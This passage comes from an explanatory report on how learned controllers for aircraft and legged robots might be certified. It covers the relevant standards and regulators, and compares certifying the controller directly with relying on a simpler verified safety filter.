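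The method is more useful for quantities that vary from run to run. Chen and Weng measured how accurately a Unitree G1 humanoid followed speed commands, and how far a four-legged Unitree Go2 moved when a swinging pendulum hit it. The pendulum test follows a draft procedure from the standards organization ASTM. Across their experiments, the range of possible averages was about 52% narrower than with other methods, or 32% narrower with 30 runs or fewer. In the pendulum test, however, the "simulators" were made-up probability distributions that did not model the robot, so the gain there did not come from physical simulation.

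### What authorities and standards bodies ask for

The most established way to handle a controller that nobody can fully verify is to put a simpler, verified safety filter around it. ASTM F3269, an industry standard published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes the switching form of this design for aircraft. Meeting the standard does not amount to approval. According to a briefing by the FAA (2024), applicants are responsible for demonstrating that their software complies with the regulations.

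The same briefing distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before the aircraft flies, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. A learned controller always computes the same output from the same input, so engineers can at least test a system that doesn't change. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps and use existing regulations as far as possible. But its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge, and its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that traditional design assurance is not enough for them.

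A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, is preparing a guideline for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. The committee has existed since 2019, and the guideline is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed it as under development.

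Even a finished guideline may not cover controllers like those in the benchmark tasks. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on reinforcement learning and the guideline's gaps in that area, with a target date of June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules for AI. EASA says its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation opened in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the latest issue of its technical guidance as "proposed".

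The main standards project for legged robots is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Cutting the power, which makes many industrial machines safe, makes a balancing robot fall. BSI, the British standards body, explains that existing standards leave these robots out because one excludes them, another covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and a third does not cover industrial sites.

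ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* page. By mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, still some way from publication. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it in Europe. The standard will not apply to household, military or space robots, so it would not cover the lunar robot.

### Certify the controller, or only its filter?

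Those who would certify only the filter argue that engineers can verify a small program with methods they already trust. According to slides from NASA, nobody yet knows how to assure machine learning within the existing methods for safety-critical systems. The underlying difficulty, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, is that those methods check software against written requirements, but a learned function comes from data. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but usually cannot do the same for a single weight in a neural network.

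A filter also has to be very reliable if the controller is not. Suppose a learned controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 flight hours, and the filter fails once in 10,000 rescues. The result is one crash in 10 million hours, 100 times the rate permitted for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. To meet that limit with the same filter, the controller could need rescuing at most once in 100,000 hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take 300,000 hours without a rescue. Demonstrating the filter's own failure rate would take 30,000 successful rescues, compared with the 1,670 in the Auto GCAS tests.

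If a designer assumes that the controller is always unsafe and relies on the filter alone, a single filter failure could be catastrophic, which the FAA's guidance forbids. The designer would need either a second, independent filter or some evidence that the controller is usually safe. According to the same NASA slides, engineers generally cannot quantify how much such protective designs help, so approval depends partly on judgment.

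Some functions are hard to protect with a filter. AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, lists as an open question whether monitors can work for every use of machine learning. A ground-collision filter has a terrain map and a reliable escape maneuver, but a filter for a walking robot may have neither. It cannot steer around an obstacle that the vision system missed, and a robot that is already losing its balance has no simple way to stop safely. *Agile But Safe* uses a neural network to decide when to intervene, so safety again depends on a learned component, which the filter was meant to avoid.

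Work on direct certification has begun, but mostly on example systems. The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for a learned system that helps an aircraft line up with the runway. DAL A is the strictest level of development assurance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), controllers trained with verification in mind passed a statistical safety check on a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor, while standard reinforcement-learning controllers earned similar rewards but failed the check. This suggests that designers can make learned controllers easier to verify. However, a check in simulation has the limits described above, and proofs on models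 are so far confined to simple systems or narrow conditions.

Some objections apply to both routes. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. A filter limits what such a system can do but does not make it easier to understand. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report that assessed run-time assurance among other techniques, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

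For now, the case for the filter is stronger than the case for direct assurance wherever engineers know a simple maneuver that restores safety, such as pulling up away from the ground. Engineers still need direct assurance of whatever the filter depends on, including the sensors and software that detect obstacles. They also need it for tasks such as balancing, where the learned controller may be the only thing keeping the robot upright.
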